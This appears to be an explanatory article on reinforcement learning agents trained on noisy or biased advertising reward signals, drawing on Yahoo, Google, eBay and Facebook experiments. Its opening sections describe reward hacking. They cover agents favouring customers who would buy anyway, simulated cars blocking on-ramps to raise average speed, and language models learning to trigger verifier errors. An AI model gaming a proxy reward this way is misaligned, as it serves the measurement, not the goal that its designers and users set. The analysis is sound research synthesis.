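# Agents that learn from outcome signals too noisy to measure their real effect

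## Outcome, effect and credit: what an agent can be rewarded for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action and then receives a number, the reward. Training changes its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so that it more often picks the ones that brought high rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so its designers can convey what they want only through the reward.

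An ad-buying program decides, whenever a person opens a web page, whether to pay to show that person an ad. The advertiser wants conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups. But people often buy things without seeing an ad for them, so an ad is worth its price only for the conversions it causes. This effect, the outcome with the ad minus the outcome without it, is called lift or incrementality. Sales records show who bought, but not who would have bought anyway, so the designers reward a proxy, a quantity they can measure, and hope that it moves with lift.

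*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) reviews the usual proxies for an ad's effect. Clicks are easy to count, but for a well-known shop they overstate the number of visits the ad caused. Some of those visitors would have typed in the address or followed an unpaid search result, even though they couldn't have clicked the ad if it hadn't been there. Conversions are more closely tied to revenue, but a buyer may have seen a dozen ads beforehand, so the industry uses rules, called attribution, to decide which ads get credit for the sale. Last-touch credit gives the whole conversion to the last ad shown or clicked before it. Another rule quoted in the paper gives 40 percent to the first ad, 40 percent to the last, and splits the rest among the ads in between. Companies use such rules to settle bills with each other, but none of these shares depends on whether the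 person would have bought without any ad.

### Two ways to count a sale

Let x be the information the program has about a person. The baseline rate p0(x) is the probability that such a person converts without the ad, and the lift t(x) is the amount the ad adds to this probability. A conversion brings the advertiser a profit of v before advertising costs, and showing the ad costs c.

Suppose that the reward counts every conversion, whether or not the agent showed an ad. Showing the ad then earns v·(p0(x) + t(x)) − c on average, and withholding it earns v·p0(x). The agent's gain from showing the ad is the difference:

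v·t(x) − c

The baseline rate cancels, so the agent should show the ad exactly when the value of its effect covers its cost. Lewis and Wong (2018) reach the same condition in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, written at Netflix, and point out that it does not depend on the baseline rate. A thousand extra conversions are worth the same to the advertiser whether they add to 1,000 or to 10,000. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* (2022) also defines the reward for showing an ad as its lift, rather than the rate at which people who see it convert.

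Now suppose that the reward counts only credited conversions, those that the credit rule assigns to the agent's ad. In the simplest case the rule assigns every conversion that follows the ad. Showing it still earns v·(p0(x) + t(x)) − c. Withholding it earns nothing, even if the person goes on to buy, because there is no ad to credit. The gain becomes:

v·(p0(x) + t(x)) − c

This is too high by v·p0(x), the value of the sales that would have happened anyway. For a loyal customer with a baseline rate of 10%, an ad with no effect at all, a profit of $50 per conversion and a cost of $1 per ad, the true gain is −$1 and the apparent gain is $50 × 0.10 − $1 = $4. Put beside this customer a newcomer who would hardly ever buy unprompted but whom the ad sometimes persuades:

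| Person | Baseline rate | Lift | True gain from the ad | Gain in credited conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customer | 10% | 0 | −$1.00 | $4.00 |
| Newcomer | 1% | 4 percentage points | $1.00 | $1.50 |

An agent trained on credited conversions shows the ad to both, and if it can afford only one ad, it picks the loyal customer. In *From Clicks to Conversions*, a short paper on recommender systems from the advertising company Criteo, Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde (2020) argue more generally that last-click credit is convenient for billing but, as a reward, favours clicks that merely correlate with sales.

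People train agents on credited conversions partly because they often have no outcomes for people who weren't shown the ad, which they would need for a comparison. Lewis and colleagues noted in 2015 that a bidder on an ad exchange (the marketplace that auctions off chances to show an ad) could track what a person did later only if it won the auction.

Credit can be defined so that it matches an ad's real effect on average. Lewis and Wong propose giving ads only the share t/(p0 + t) of each conversion. For the newcomer that is 80%, and 80% of the $2.50 that an ad's conversions bring in on average is $2, exactly v·t(x). For the loyal customer the share is zero. *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (2020) builds a more elaborate rule under which the expected total credit also equals the conversions that the ads caused. Both rules need an estimate of lift first, and a trustworthy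 estimate takes an experiment. Credit rules used in practice can also give ads too little credit. A rule that requires a click misses everybody who saw the ad, didn't click, and bought in a shop the next day.

### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve what the reward was meant to measure. It does not require cunning. The agent above does not model the credit rule; it has only learned that reward follows ads for loyal customers.

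*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur. The two customers in the table also produce a reversal when the agent can show only one ad, because showing it to the loyal customer yields more credited conversions but showing it to the newcomer yields more profit.

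Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, a pair of rewards is unhackable under this definition only when both rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Almost every proxy that anyone would use is therefore hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability alone does not determine whether the trained policy performs well or badly.

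Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speed goes with shorter journeys. Cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

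The advertising example passes the same test. Suppose the base policy tosses a coin to decide which of the two customers gets the single ad. Across the four combinations of customer and action, credited reward and true reward have a weak positive correlation of about 0.26, so credited conversions look like a usable proxy. Tossing the coin earns the advertiser an average of $5.50 per pair of customers. An agent trained on credited reward learns to always choose the loyal customer, which earns only $4.50, while always choosing the newcomer earns $6.50.

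### Noise and bias

Even an agent rewarded for every conversion has a problem, because conversions vary for reasons unrelated to ads, such as people getting paid, going on holiday or needing new shoes. This is also a fault in the reward, but a different kind of fault from the one in the credit rule.

If the agent shows the ad with probability π, its expected reward is π times the average reward for showing it plus (1 − π) times the average reward for withholding it. This rises with π at a rate equal to the gap between the two averages, and the agent learns from that gap. Adding the same amount to both averages leaves the gap unchanged. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a textbook chapter on algorithms that adjust the policy directly, proves the general result that subtracting any quantity from the reward, even a random one, leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the quantity does not vary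 with the action. This holds because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so a term that is the same for every action cancels out on average. The subtraction can still greatly change the variance of the updates, and with it the speed of learning.

Noise that averages to zero whatever the agent does therefore leaves the expected direction of learning alone and raises the price in data. For a comparison of two groups of N people each, Lewis and colleagues give the effect's expected size, in units of its own standard error, as

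√(N/2) × (effect / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from person to person. Solving for N shows that the data needed grow with σ² divided by the square of the effect. Half the effect takes four times the people.

In the example, revenue from people like the loyal customer is $50 one time in ten and otherwise zero, so its standard deviation is $15. Establishing at three standard errors that the ad loses $1 each time it is shown, rather than breaking even, takes 4,050 people in each group. If the loss were 50 cents, it would take 16,200. An ad's effect on real sales is harder to measure, because the standard deviation was typically ten times the mean in the Yahoo experiments that Lewis and colleagues reviewed, compared with three times in this example.

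Bias that depends on the action, by contrast, remains in the difference between the actions' rewards, which is what the agent follows. The credited reward adds v·p0(x), here $5, to showing the ad and nothing to withholding it. After a million ads the agent will have measured the apparent profit of $4 to within a cent or two, but that figure will still be $5 too high.

The biased reward is also much easier to learn from. Withholding an ad earns a credited reward of exactly zero, with no noise, and the false profit of $4 is larger than the true loss of $1. Detecting the false profit at three standard errors takes about 130 ads, while detecting the true loss takes about 8,100 people. A designer who looks only at how quickly and steadily the reward rises will prefer the credit rule.

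Researchers who train language models make nearly the same distinction. Their reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong and sometimes makes mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call these errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is truly right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the model wrote. Even random errors don't simply average to zero, because they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate that if the verifier passes a fraction a of wrong answers and fails a fraction b of right ones, this difference is multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. If a and b are both 20%, J is 0.6. In their model, training still moves towards right answers when J is above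 zero, though more slowly, and moves towards wrong answers when J is below zero.

That result applies to long training in an idealised model. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. An agent that runs out of data halfway has, for practical purposes, not learned the task, even if its updates pointed in the right direction on average.

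Egashira and colleagues point out that a model may learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, whereas the rate of random errors stays constant through training. In the example of the two customers, the credited reward overstates the value of an ad by $2.75 on average while a coin flip decides who gets it. Once the agent has learned to pick the loyal customer, the reward overstates it by $5. An audit of the reward before training would therefore have underestimated the error after training.

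### Getting lift from an experiment

Nobody observes one person's lift, because on a given day a person either has the chance to see the ad or does not, and only the outcome that follows can be observed. Lift therefore has to be estimated by comparing different people, and the estimate depends on which people are compared.

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can produce selection bias, the error that arises when the two groups already differed in how likely they were to buy. Lewis and Wong list several sources of it. Some people are readier to buy than others, marketers target the readiest, rival advertisers compete for the same people, and people decide for themselves when to be online. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the last source with a one-day campaign on Yahoo. The ad seemed to have doubled brand-related searches among people who saw it, but searches rose almost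 as much in a control group that saw an unrelated ad. People who browse a lot on a particular day see more ads and also do more of everything else online. The ad actually increased searches by 5.1 percent.

A randomised experiment removes the difference between the groups by choosing at random who is eligible to see the ad. The rest, who are not shown it, are the holdout. If the groups are large, they contain about the same proportions of ready buyers and heavy browsers. The holdout's conversion rate then estimates p0, and the eligible group's estimates p0 plus the effect of eligibility, so the difference between the two rates estimates that effect. Not everyone who is eligible will see the ad. If only 60% do, and the eligible group converts 0.3 percentage points more often than the holdout, the lift among those who saw it is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5 percentage points. Lewis and Wong build their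 method on this correction, which economists call an instrumental-variable estimate.

A randomised holdout estimates the ad's average effect. Splitting the results by x gives estimates of t(x), the effect on people with characteristics x, but leaves fewer people in each comparison. Randomisation also doesn't remove noise. Suppose all 10,000 people eligible for the ad see it and 1,050 convert, while 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the holdout convert. The estimated lift is half a percentage point with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the ad may well have had no effect.

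An advertiser can have an unbiased reward that is too noisy to learn from, or one that looks less noisy but is biased and trains the agent to target people who would have bought anyway. Both may lead to disappointing sales, but more data helps only with noise. The eight cases that follow range from display ads at Yahoo to language models trained on clicks and on faulty marks. The question in each is whether noise or bias was the problem, and what the agent learned.

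## Twenty-five Yahoo experiments: how much noise hides an ad's effect

Between 2007 and 2011, five large American retailers and two financial firms tested their banner ads on Yahoo in 25 randomised experiments, using $2.8 million worth of advertising. Lewis and Rao, who did much of the work as researchers at Yahoo, analysed the results in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013). They had data that advertisers usually lack, because the retailers could match individual Yahoo users to their purchases, including those in physical shops, where these companies made most of their sales. The financial firms counted new accounts, which Lewis and Rao valued at $1,000 each. Eligibility for each ad was random, which removed selection bias but left the problem of noise.

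The median campaign cost $75,000, ran for two weeks and reached over a million people. But in the median retail campaign, the standard deviation of sales from person to person was 9.8 times the mean, because most people bought nothing from the retailer in those weeks and the few who did spent far more than the average. The ratio is even higher for cars. Lewis and Rao estimate that it is about 20 over a month for a manufacturer that sells 15% of new cars, if people buy a new car every five years.

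Lewis and Rao judge each campaign by its return on investment (ROI), which is the profit the ad causes minus the cost of the ad, as a percentage of that cost. An ad that does nothing has an ROI of −100%, and one that just pays for itself has an ROI of 0%. Across the 19 retail campaigns, the median standard error of the estimated ROI was 26.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a retailer who measured an ROI of 25% could say only that the true figure was probably between −26% and 76%. Adding the six financial campaigns raises the median standard error to about 52 points, because a new customer is worth a lot to a bank or broker and few people become one in a given month. The journal version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), also reports a median confidence interval more than 100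 points wide.

### A typical campaign, step by step

To show where the uncertainty comes from, Lewis and Rao build a hypothetical campaign from typical figures in the retail experiments. The ads cost $0.14 per person. Over the two weeks, people spend an average of $7 each at the shop, with a standard deviation of $75. The shop's gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for the goods, is 50%.

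Suppose the campaign is a good one, with an ROI of 25%. It must then bring in $0.14 × 1.25 = $0.175 of gross profit per person. At a margin of 50%, that takes $0.35 of extra sales, an increase of 5%. The experiment therefore has to find a difference of 35 cents between two groups of people whose spending varies by $75:

effect / σ = 0.35 / 75 ≈ 0.0047

With two groups of equal size, the share of all variation in sales that the ad explains, called R², is a quarter of the square of this ratio:

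R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054

About five millionths of the variation in what people spend comes from the ad, and the rest comes from everything else in their lives. As in the earlier comparison of two groups of N people, multiplying effect / σ by √(N/2) gives t, the effect's expected size in standard errors. For a million people per group:

t = √500,000 × 0.0047 ≈ 3.3

An experiment of this size would detect the ad's effect about 95% of the time if the advertiser accepts a 5% risk of declaring a useless ad effective. With 100,000 people per group, which would be enormous in most fields, t falls to 1.04 and the experiment misses the effect 74% of the time.

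Lewis and Rao use t = 3 as the mark of a reliable test. Solving for N gives 18 × (σ / effect)², which for the 35 cents is about 830,000 people per group. This only establishes that the ad did something. An advertiser also wants to know whether the ad made money, and there the gap to be measured is narrower. The difference between an ROI of 10% and one of 0% is 1.4 cents of profit per person, or 2.8 cents of sales, so

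N = 18 × (75 / 0.028)² ≈ 129 million per group

Two such groups would include most of the population of the United States. The table lists what this typical campaign would require and how many of Lewis and Rao's experiments reached t = 3. The formula above gives the required group sizes and costs.

| What the advertiser wants to tell apart | Experiments that could do it, of 25 | People needed per group | Cost of the ads |
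|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (−100% ROI) and break-even (0%) | 10 | 1.3 million | $180,000 |
| Break-even and 50% ROI | 3 | 5.2 million | $720,000 |
| Break-even and 10% ROI | 0 | 129 million | $18 million |
| Break-even and 5% ROI | 0 | 517 million | $72 million |

Even the most precise of the 25 experiments would have needed to be seven times larger to distinguish a 10% return from a 0% return. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger, and the median financial one 1,241 times. Differences of this size matter to advertisers because, as Lewis and Rao point out, a 5% return over two weeks amounts to more than 100% a year. Detecting a 5% annual return would multiply the data needed by another 676, the square of the 26 fortnights in a year.

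The calculation also assumes the margin is known. Lewis and colleagues note that with a margin of 40% instead of 50%, the same 35 cents of extra sales would only cover the cost of the ads.

### Small steps and long waits

The experiments differed a lot in precision, partly because some firms had much more volatile sales than others. Estimates for the same firm generally became more precise when the firm spent more per person. One retailer ran two $180,000 campaigns. The first spent 11 cents on each of 1.6 million people, and its ROI estimate had a standard error of 57 percentage points. The second spent 39 cents on each of 460,000 people, and its standard error was 15 points. The uncertainty about sales per person was nearly the same in both, about 20 cents. But an ad that costs more per person must have a larger effect to earn the same percentage return, which makes the effect easier to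 detect.

The noise is a particular problem for an agent that learns by making small changes and watching what happens. Lewis and Rao show that when an advertiser compares two levels of spending, the variance of the estimated return on the extra money is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them. In the typical campaign with a million people per group, comparing 14 cents of ads with none gives a standard error of about 38 points of ROI, while comparing 16 cents with 14 gives a standard error of about 265 points. An advertiser can find out fairly easily that a very large change of policy was a mistake, but it is close to hopeless to look for the best level of spending by adjusting it a cent or two at a time, as an optimising program would naturally do.

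Counting sales for longer doesn't necessarily help either, because each additional week adds a full week of unrelated purchases but only what is left of the ad's effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that another week weakens the test if its expected effect is less than about half the average effect of the earlier weeks. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week is worth including only if the effect is still at least about 1.75%. Experimenters therefore usually stop counting after one to four weeks. An agent rewarded for sales in that period gets a less noisy signal, but it will undervalue ads that work slowly.

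### Likely buyers are easier to find than effects

Data that can barely be used to detect the ad's effect are ample for learning who buys. Lewis and Rao do not make this comparison, but their figures allow it. Suppose two groups of people see no ads, one spends $7 per person on average and the other $14, and the standard deviation is $75 in both. Detecting the difference between the groups at t = 3 takes 18 × (75 / 7)², or about 2,100 people per group, compared with 830,000 for the 35-cent effect. The difference is 20 times the effect, so detecting it takes 1/400 as many people. Bigger spenders probably also vary more. If the standard deviation of the $14 group were $150, the comparison would take about 5,200 people per group, still only about 1/160 of the number needed to detect the ad's effect.

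An agent learning from sales will therefore learn who is likely to buy long before it learns whom the ad persuades. This is harmless if the reward counts every sale, because baseline spending then cancels out. If the reward counts only sales credited to the ad, it includes the $7 difference as though the ad had caused it.

Lewis and Rao give an example of how far selection can outweigh an ad's causal effect. An ad costs half a cent to show, each person sees it once, and a sale brings $30 of profit, so the ad breaks even if it wins over one person in 6,000. In their example, the advertiser targets people who have a "10% higher" probability of buying anyway, and Lewis and Rao conclude that this selection effect is 600 times the causal effect. The arithmetic works only if they mean 10 percentage points, since 0.10 divided by 1/6,000 is 600. They call this degree of targeting "very modest", but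 a difference of 10 percentage points is large. If 1% of people would normally buy and targeting raises this by a tenth, to 1.1%, the selection effect is 6 times the causal one. Their point still holds, because even a factor of 6 would make a break-even ad look very profitable.

Lewis and Rao warn that a hidden difference between the people who saw the ad and those who didn't could easily explain one ten-thousandth of the variation in sales (an R² of 0.0001). With two equal groups and a standard deviation of $75, that corresponds to a gap of $1.50 per person, more than four times the effect of the successful campaign. A gap that size would make an ad with no effect appear to have an ROI of over 400%.

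In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, said it was straightforward to measure an ad's impact by comparing the purchases of people who had and hadn't seen it. His method gave an estimated improvement of 300%. Experiments at eBay and Facebook later showed how large the errors from such comparisons are in practice.

### Picking the winner

Noise that averages to zero can still mislead an advertiser who runs several campaigns and keeps the one with the best result, because the noise in that result is usually favourable.

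The median standard error, 26.1 points, can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters, though Lewis and Rao don't make this calculation themselves. Suppose a retailer tries ten campaigns with the same true ROI, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with that standard error. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the campaign that looks best will appear about 40 points better than it is. If all ten campaigns lose 20% of their cost, the best-looking one will typically appear to earn 20%. It doesn't matter which of the ten equal campaigns the retailer picks, but a retailer who believes the estimate will put next year's budget into a campaign that loses money. If some of the ten are measured less precisely than others, the least precisely measured are the most likely to look best.

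Requiring a statistically significant result does not solve this. Lewis and Rao mention in a footnote that when a weak test does detect an effect, the estimate will be too high. In the typical campaign with 100,000 people per group, the standard error of the ROI is about 120 points. To rule out at the 5% level that the ad had no effect, the measured ROI has to be nearly 100%. The true figure was 25%, so every campaign that passes the test looks roughly four times as profitable as it is, or more.

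People inside the company may also select favorable estimates. Lewis and Rao consider a media buyer whose bonus depends on what the manager believes about a campaign's ROI. The buyer can report only the good estimates, or try different control variables until the estimate improves. With estimates this imprecise, the manager will find it very hard to prove the buyer wrong. A program that proposes many campaigns and is rewarded for the highest measured return can produce the same kind of selection without any intent to mislead.

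If advertisers learned from experience what their ads were worth, similar companies should spend similar amounts on advertising. Lewis and Rao looked at a few industries in which the main competitors resemble each other. Three online brokers, E*Trade, Scottrade and TD Ameritrade, had similar businesses and reported identical gross margins, but spent 12.6%, 8.5% and 1.8% of their revenue on advertising. In fast food, Burger King spent 12.9% and McDonald's 3.5%. As Lewis and Rao acknowledge, this isn't conclusive, since companies can have good reasons to pursue different strategies. But it is what we would expect if companies rarely suffered for wrong beliefs about advertising.

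Later evidence points more directly to mistakes. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman estimated the effects of television ads for 288 brands of packaged goods. Without randomised experiments, they relied on quirks in how stations sell airtime, which make the exact timing and location of ads partly accidental. For more than 80% of the brands, the ROI of a given week's advertising was negative. They suggest that managers may have started out with mistaken beliefs, some of them from analyses that did not remove selection bias. They also suspect that some managers fear for their careers if the ads prove unprofitable. Their conversations with managers supported both explanations, so noise is probably only part of the reason for the unprofitable advertising.

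### Where the problem is smaller

Lewis and Rao exempt small firms and new products from their conclusion. ROI depends on the extra sales in dollars, while the noise grows with a company's existing sales. A $100,000 campaign that pays for itself may double the sales of a new product but be undetectable among the ordinary fluctuations in a department store's sales. Lewis and colleagues also exempt single goods that a company sells directly to customers.

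Lewis and Rao imagine a Super Bowl ad that could be shown to a random half of the 100 million viewers. They assume that a company spends 5% of its revenue on advertising, so it needs annual revenue of at least $2.1 billion to afford the ad. With a margin of 50%, its revenue must be below $3.5 billion for it to distinguish a 10% ROI from break-even. For a 5% ROI, the upper limit falls to $1.7 billion, so no company with that margin could both afford the ad and distinguish that return from break-even. Lewis and Rao think their main conclusion holds despite the exceptions, because large advertisers account for most of the money spent.

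Subtracting the part of each person's purchases that past sales predict can remove some of the noise, because somebody who bought a lot last month will probably buy more than average this month with or without the ad. In the Yahoo data this reduced the variance by up to 40%, and the standard errors above already include that reduction wherever past sales were available. Removing half of the variance is as good as doubling the number of people, but it lowers the standard error by only 29%. To make the standard error ten times smaller, the control variables would have to predict 99% of the variation in what people buy. MSI's *Enhancing Power of Marketing Experiments Using Observational Data* reports gains of 10–20% in accuracy from a related method, which uses old customer data to identify the people most likely to respond.

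Another way to get more data is to pool campaigns. Lewis and Rao think some companies could learn the average return on their advertising by repeatedly running $500,000 experiments. But they doubt this would help much in judging any one campaign, because each result is such weak evidence that a sensible advertiser's estimate for that campaign would stay close to the average.

Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, pooled 432 experiments on Google's ad network, with 2.2 billion observations. The ads clearly worked on average. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions by 8%. Yet of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions, only 53 showed a significant increase on their own. Google did not share information about the campaigns beyond their measured lift, so the researchers could not tell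 which kinds of ad did better or whether the ads were worth the money.

Effects on visits are easier to measure than effects on conversions. In the Google experiments, they were significant in 195 of 347 cases, a much higher proportion than for conversions. But the additional visitors were less likely to buy than the usual ones, and a 10% increase in visits came with only about a 5% increase in conversions. An agent rewarded for visits as if every visit were equally valuable would learn faster but spend too much.

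### Ghost ads

Many people eligible for an ad never see it, because they don't visit the right pages or because another advertiser outbids the campaign. In some experiments, 3% or less of eligible people see the ad. Comparing everyone eligible with the whole holdout gives an unbiased estimate, but the random purchases of people who would never see the ad add noise to both groups. The experimenter can easily drop these people from the eligible group, but not from the holdout, because nobody knows who there would have seen the ad.

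The older solution is to buy ads for a charity and show them to the holdout in place of the real ones, so that whoever sees the charity's ad would have seen the advertiser's. *When Less Is More* (Johnson, Lewis and Reiley, 2017) reports an experiment that used control ads with three million Yahoo users and found that a retailer's campaign had raised sales by 3.6%. Half of the sales during the campaign could not have been affected by the ads, and discarding those data made the estimate 31% more precise. According to the paper, this was equivalent to having 5.3 million users.

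But control ads cost money, and they no longer work on platforms that choose the audience for each ad. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) explain why in *Ghost Ads*, using the example of a luxury shoe brand whose control ad is for a charity that rescues sea turtles. The platform learns from clicks that the shoe ad does well with people who read about fashion and the turtle ad with people who read about nature. The two audiences then differ in how many shoes they would have bought anyway, so the platform's learning reintroduces selection bias into a randomised experiment.

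With ghost ads, the holdout sees the ads it would have seen if the advertiser had stayed away. Whenever the shoe ad would have won the auction for a place on the page, the platform records a "ghost" and shows the runner-up. On Google's network, winning the auction doesn't guarantee that an ad appears, because a website can reject it afterwards. Johnson and colleagues therefore have the platform first run a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad, for people in both groups. Anyone for whom the ad wins this auction counts as a predicted viewer. The platform then holds the real auction, leaving the shoe ad out for the holdout. The experimenter compares the predicted viewers in the two groups and corrects for those in the eligible group who didn't see the ad, only 0.1% in the first application.

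Only the first ghost ad for each person in the holdout is reliable. Seeing the ad may lead someone to visit the shop's website, which may then lead to more ads, and the platform can't know who in the holdout would have done the same. The first ghost ad is still enough to identify the two groups to compare, and researchers can discard everything people bought before it.

The first application was a two-week campaign by an online sports retailer, aimed at people who had recently looked at its products. Such people are likely to buy anyway, so credited sales are least trustworthy for this kind of campaign. The ads raised sales by 10.8% (t = 3.45) on a budget of only $30,500. Ghost ads reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 5.9 to 16.4, depending on the outcome, relative to a comparison of everyone eligible. Without them, the experiment would have needed roughly 6 to 16 times as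 many people for the same precision.

Johnson and colleagues present this as an improvement on Lewis and Rao's pessimistic outlook, and it is one for testing whether an ad has any effect. The retailer's sales were about as volatile as those in the Yahoo experiments, with a standard deviation 10.1 times the mean. The retailer had some other advantages, since it sold only online and showed each person about 20 ads.

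But ghost ads only remove people who would never have seen the ad. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, everyone in the treatment group sees it, so the $75 standard deviation and the 129 million people already reflect that improvement. The sports retailer's ads brought in about $110,000 of extra sales, with a standard error of about $32,000. Assuming a 50% margin, the ROI was about 80%, with a standard error of 52 percentage points. A campaign that only broke even would produce a result at least that good about one time in sixteen.

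## eBay and Facebook: credited sales checked against experiments

The Yahoo experiments showed how uncertain even an unbiased estimate of lift can be. Researchers at eBay and Facebook also measured bias, by estimating the effect of the same ads from an experiment and from the data companies ordinarily rely on, then comparing the results.

### Searches for "eBay"

Search ads appear above or beside a search engine's unpaid results, and the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. Many companies buy ads on searches for their own names, although the top unpaid result usually leads to the same website. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines for all searches that included its name, such as "ebay shoes", but kept them running on Google.

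Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6% after eBay stopped paying for ads there. Most of that fall was seasonal. Using traffic from Google as a comparison, they estimated that the loss from stopping the ads was only 0.5%, because people who no longer saw the ad used the free link instead. The estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a loss of 4% of all clicks, or roughly a tenth of those eBay had been paying for, would also fit the data. Even then, eBay would have been paying mostly for visitors who would have come to its site without the ad.

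In January 2013 eBay repeated the test in Germany, switching off the ads in eight of the sixteen states, chosen at random. The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015) reports no measurable effect on sales. With so few states, the test was noisy and could easily have missed an effect of 1%.

### The regional test

Somebody who types "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul" may not know that eBay has one for sale, so an ad has more room to affect what they do. eBay bid on over 100 million such keywords and combinations, using algorithms it updated daily. To measure the ads' effect, it stopped buying them on Google for 60 days in 68 of the 210 media regions of the United States.

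The researchers drew 133 regions at random and split them into groups of 68 and 65, discarding several splits in which the two groups' past sales had not moved together. They then tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. Using groups whose past sales had moved together made the comparison more precise, and the coin toss kept eBay from choosing the regions where ads mattered least.

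eBay's credit rule assigned a purchase to an ad if the buyer had clicked on the ad in the previous 24 hours. In the regions without ads, credited sales fell by more than 72%. (They didn't fall to zero because Google and eBay sometimes disagreed about where a person was.) Total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads had added 0.66% to them, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points, so the ads may have done nothing at all.

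eBay kept its own figures secret, so the researchers estimated profitability from public ones, which put annual US revenue at $2,881 million and spending on search ads at $51 million. On those figures, a 0.66% increase in sales is worth about $19 million, or 37 cents for each dollar spent on ads, which is an ROI of −63%. The ads would have had to raise sales by 1.8% to break even.

Blake and colleagues also calculated ROI from data collected before the test, using a regression that related revenue to ad spending across regions and days. Companies often use some version of this method.

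| Method | Estimated ROI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| Regression allowing for region and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
| Experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% |

The simple regression has the narrowest interval of the three but the largest error, so choosing by precision alone would favor the least accurate method.

The experiment's interval barely excludes break-even, and would include it if eBay had actually spent 3% less than the public figure. But Blake and colleagues made a second estimate that relates revenue directly to spending in the experiment. It gives a return of 20 cents per dollar spent, an ROI of −80%, and excludes break-even by a wide margin.

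### Why a click predicts a sale

The regression goes wrong because eBay's spending depends partly on what customers do. eBay pays for each click on a search ad, whereas an ad in a printed newspaper costs the same however readers respond. When more people in a region want a guitar, more of them search for one and click, so eBay spends more and sells more even if the ads have no effect.

A click on a search ad shows an intention to buy. People who search for a guitar want one, and those who click on eBay's link are willing to buy it there. Many of them know eBay and would have reached the site without the ad. A click therefore predicts a sale very well but is poor evidence that the ad caused it. Even so, in 2013 Google told advertisers on its help pages to calculate ROI from the revenue of sales made through their ads, which includes sales to people who would have reached the site anyway.

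Experiments that measure clicks rather than sales can still overstate an ad's effect. In the regional test, about 58% of the lost paid clicks did not come back through unpaid links. Google's researchers had reported 89% from experiments with other advertisers. By this measure most paid clicks were incremental, but eBay lost almost no sales when it lost those clicks. Blake and colleagues point out that a shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in one session, so eBay can lose clicks without losing the shopper.

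### New customers and regular ones

The ads' effect varied widely between customers, which the average doesn't show. The ads brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year, or not at all for over a year. They had almost no effect on people who bought more than about three times a year.

But regular customers did most of the clicking, so eBay spent most of the money on them. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made 4% of their purchases after clicking on a search ad. The credit rule favoured regular customers over new ones, just as it favoured the loyal customer over the newcomer in the earlier example.

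The effect of search ads did not visibly depend on the kind of product. Blake and colleagues found a significant effect in fewer than 5% of 378 product categories, no more than chance alone would produce. They conclude that search ads work by informing people, and that most people already know what eBay sells. An agent that knew only what a person was searching for would have had little basis for deciding whether to show an ad, but one that knew the person's purchase history could have learned who didn't need to see one.

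All three researchers worked for eBay's research laboratory. As the buyer of these ads, eBay had no obvious interest in finding that they were useless, but it decided which figures the researchers could publish.

### Smaller firms and rival bidders

Blake and colleagues expected their result to hold for other famous brands but perhaps not for new or small firms. They measured only short-term sales and did not calculate the value of customers who may keep buying for years after an ad brings them in.

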